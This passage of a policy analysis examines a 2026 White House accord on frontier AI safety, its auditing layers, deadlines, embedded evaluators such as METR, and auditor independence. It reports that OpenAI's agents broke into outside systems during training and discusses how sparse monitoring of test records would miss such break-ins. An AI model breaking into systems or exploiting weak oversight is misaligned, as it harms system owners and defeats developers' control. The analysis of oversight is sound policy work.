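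The AI Office now has both the documents that the companies volunteered and their formal replies, so it could run a simpler check by comparing them. If the formal replies contain incident logs or engineers' warnings that the companies had left out before, the legal demand obtained information that the possibility of a demand had not. If they contain little new information, either the first answers were nearly complete or the companies are still withholding something. Inspecting the models and interviewing staff could help show which. The office could publish the dates of its questions and the companies' replies, and the number of new documents each formal request produced, without revealing company secrets.

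## The September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, at the White House's request, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page agreement on how the companies should check their own models. This came five weeks after the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies. The agreement had no penalty for breaking it and, at first, no deadlines. The companies agreed to dates in December, and by then two of them had also given outside evaluators unusually deep access to their work.

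### What the six companies signed

News reports use two names for the agreement. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, but Trump published it online as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" here just means AI, and Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

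The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 White House commitments but not this accord.

The accord describes four layers of checks:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
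- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the monitoring works.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

The first layer improves on the 2023 commitments by also covering training. Those commitments mostly concerned tests before a model's release, but OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems while the company was still training and testing them.

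However, the accord says only that companies "should" take these steps, and it does not require them to publish what their auditors find. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it names no auditors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump, who called the accord "morally binding", also compared it to a constitution. The comparison is poor because American courts enforce the Constitution.

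### Controls that work "as intended"

The external auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully approve a very weak control.

Suppose Brackwater, the invented AI company, searches a random 1% of its test records for signs that its agents broke into other systems. The records contain four break-ins, as many as Anthropic eventually found in its own, so Brackwater has about a 4% chance of finding at least one. The auditor confirms that Brackwater searches 1% of its records every month, as its policy requires, and the board committee receives a clean report. Searching 10% would raise the chance to 34%, but the accord doesn't require it.

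Wheeler (2026) makes this criticism in general terms in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's supporters could reply that an auditor may still criticise a 1% search as inadequate, and a good auditor probably would. But Brackwater chooses the auditor and can word the contract to exclude that question.

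The board committee has a similar weakness. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who overrule him risk losing their seats. A committee like this can be useful if the chief executive doesn't know about a problem, but it is much less useful if the chief executive knows and wants to go ahead anyway.

### The call to slow down

In September, before the accord, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. Amodei then published a long essay on how to slow the most advanced AI development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that it needed to slow down, according to Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They note that any of these companies could have slowed down alone at any time, but that the proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

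Trump offered neither a slowdown nor a regulator. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Amodei signed anyway, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he would prefer a law that requires leading companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The law would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

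Unlike the accord, this plan gives someone the power to say no. An evaluator with access to a company's systems could check the waiting period fairly easily. Because the plan would apply to every leading American company, a careful one would not fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying. Concern about falling behind was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its own promise to pause. The plan would not bind Chinese companies, however, so American companies could make the same argument about Chinese rivals. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That worry is reasonable for any law that the regulated companies help to write, but it applies even more strongly to an accord that lets each company set its own standards.

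### What happened to the threat of a law

In early September, it looked as if Congress might act. Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

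Within a day of the first report, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described new disagreements over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the chance to legislate before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

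A separate AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, failed the same day when a Republican objected. Warner has promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). One objection can stop a bill that a senator tries to pass by unanimous consent, so the failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

No law was about to pass, but the accord may have made it easier for politicians to do nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Duball writes that Johnson also told reporters technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*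 that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

A weak threat of legislation tends to produce a weak accord, as in the earlier model of voluntary agreements. Signing can then weaken the threat further. If a law would cost Brackwater 100 and signing an accord cuts the law's chance of passing from 10% to 7%, signing is worth 3 to Brackwater even if it cares nothing about safety. Companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, so signing probably required little more of them.

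However, the prospect of a law puts pressure only on companies that expect to be worse off under it, and that may not be true of all six. Amodei is asking for a law, and the Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which many companies dislike.

The election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, and OpenAI and Anthropic have supported a federal bill. But Trump still opposes legislation, and overriding a veto would require two-thirds of each chamber. A company deciding in December whether to take the accord seriously should expect a somewhat higher chance of a law than it did in September, though probably still a modest one.

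### The deadlines agreed in December

Soon after the signing, Trump appointed a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee his AI policy. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). On 3 December, members of the force met the six companies and agreed on the dates below, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column covers whether anyone outside would notice a failure.

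| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Would outsiders notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company usually describes its teams |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Probably, if journalists ask for a name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if it publishes them |
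| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Unlikely |

Deadlines help because they remove an excuse. Before December, a company with no auditor could say indefinitely that it was still looking for the right one, but from 1 January it will have missed the deadline. In the earlier example, Brackwater gains 30 by breaking its promise and loses future trust worth 45 if people recognise the breach. If half its audience accepts the excuse, its expected loss is 22.5, so it breaks the promise. If a deadline means that nobody accepts the excuse, the expected loss rises to 45, so Brackwater hires the auditor.

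This works only for promises that outsiders can check, and the roadmap is the only item that companies have to announce. The board review is the weakest promise, since the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that never held the review could still say it had aimed to. Stan notes that the auditors also have no date by which they must finish. Brackwater could meet the deadline by hiring a firm on 30 December, even if it asked the firm to start in the summer.

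The Seoul commitments are a discouraging precedent. They also had a public deadline, and six of the sixteen signatories still had no safety framework ten months after that deadline. However, the audience for the 2026 accord includes the president, who wants to be seen to have made a successful deal. His government also buys AI and has already suspended one company's model. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right, even though the task force has no stated power to penalise anyone.

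The White House would be an unreliable judge, though. It could overlook a failure by a company it likes and punish one it is already quarrelling with, as it was with Anthropic earlier in the year. Companies would then have more reason to please the president than to keep the accord. Publishing each company's progress against the accord's dates would make favouritism easier to spot.

None of the deadlines had arrived by 6 December. The first real test will be whether Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX name auditors by the end of December, because OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators and may only need to relabel an existing arrangement.

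### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees'. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both announcements came after the accord, but also after months of embarrassing incidents, so it is hard to say what prompted them.

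| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Up to the company |
| Who decides to publish | METR | The assessor | No duty to publish |
| What the company can change | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, and it can request delays | Depends on the contract |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

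Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The company compares the METR staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly accurate. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. But bank examiners usually have to keep their findings secret, whereas METR can publish, so the public may learn more from METR.

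METR used that freedom on 20 October, when it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by working against their developers. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

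This finding is far more useful than a pass or a fail. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, the case for its safety weakens with every improvement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later. METR hadn't concluded that the company should stop, so Anthropic did not ignore a verdict. But if an evaluator had wanted more evidence before the next release, it could only have asked for it.

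The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Readers have to trust METR about what those examples contained, but METR has little reason to exaggerate a problem at a company whose cooperation it needs.

### Who should pay the auditor?

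An evaluator's independence depends partly on money. METR has in the past refused payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire is a commercial company with investors, so it may have more to lose from annoying a potential customer. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit.

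An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters a lot. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

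The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories, which probably explains why more honest reports led factories to pollute less. Still, the six companies could copy most of the design without a new law. Each could pay into a shared fund, and an outside party could assign the auditors. The task force could ask for this before 31 December at almost no cost.

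Even a fully independent evaluator might not check whether a company has kept its promises. METR, for example, reviewed whether Anthropic's models were dangerous. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine reviews in which an outside party assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. They argue that such reviews could increase compliance and reassure outsiders, but could also leak secrets, cost money and damage reputations. They think practices borrowed from other industries could reduce these problems.

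A compliance review is closer to a judge's work, but the reviewer still needs authority to interpret the policy. Suppose a reviewer finds that Brackwater's "update" was a new model and should have gone through a full round of tests. Brackwater can reply that the reviewer has misread the policy, as OpenAI replied to the Midas Project. One extra sentence in the contract making the reviewer's interpretation final would settle that dispute, and another could delay the release until the tests are finished. A hired evaluator could act as an adjudicator if the contract included both sentences, but with neither it could only offer well-informed criticism.

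Well-informed critics can still influence a company that cares what they think. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when METR published its review, and investors may pay attention to an evaluator that has seen the company's internal records. This pressure would be weaker at a company whose investors care only about growth.

### The argument over the accord

The best argument for the accord is that nothing else was realistic in September. Congress had stalled and Trump opposed legislation, yet within ten weeks six competitors had agreed to outside audits and set dates for hiring the auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering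 professor quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, sees it as an attempt to balance regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg told reporters that it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". Sacks treated it more like a finished job, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

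Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when restraint is expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. After the summer's hacks, computer scientist Robin Jia warned against putting "so much faith in self-policing." Such hacks will do more harm as models improve.

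Evidence for both sides emerged that same week. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, though no law or contract required it to. The next day, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. The halt shows that a company can restrain itself, but it came when the public was paying close attention. An auditor would be most useful when almost nobody outside the company is watching, as was the case when the warnings arrived.

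Supporters and critics could agree that the accord would be better if companies did not each write their own standards. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry, which could write the common standard that the accord lacks. If that body required companies to search all their test records for break-ins, Brackwater's auditor could no longer approve a search of only 1% of them.

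Much would depend on who controls the standards body. The six companies have already agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Suppose they currently search 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of their records, and each votes only for a standard that it already meets. If the vote must be unanimous, the standard will be 1%. If four votes are enough, it could be 10%. An independent board could choose 100%, but the companies would need a reason to obey it. The nuclear industry's institute was backed by an insurer and a licensing regulator, and an AI standards body would need something comparable, such as a rule that the government buys models only from companies that meet its standards.
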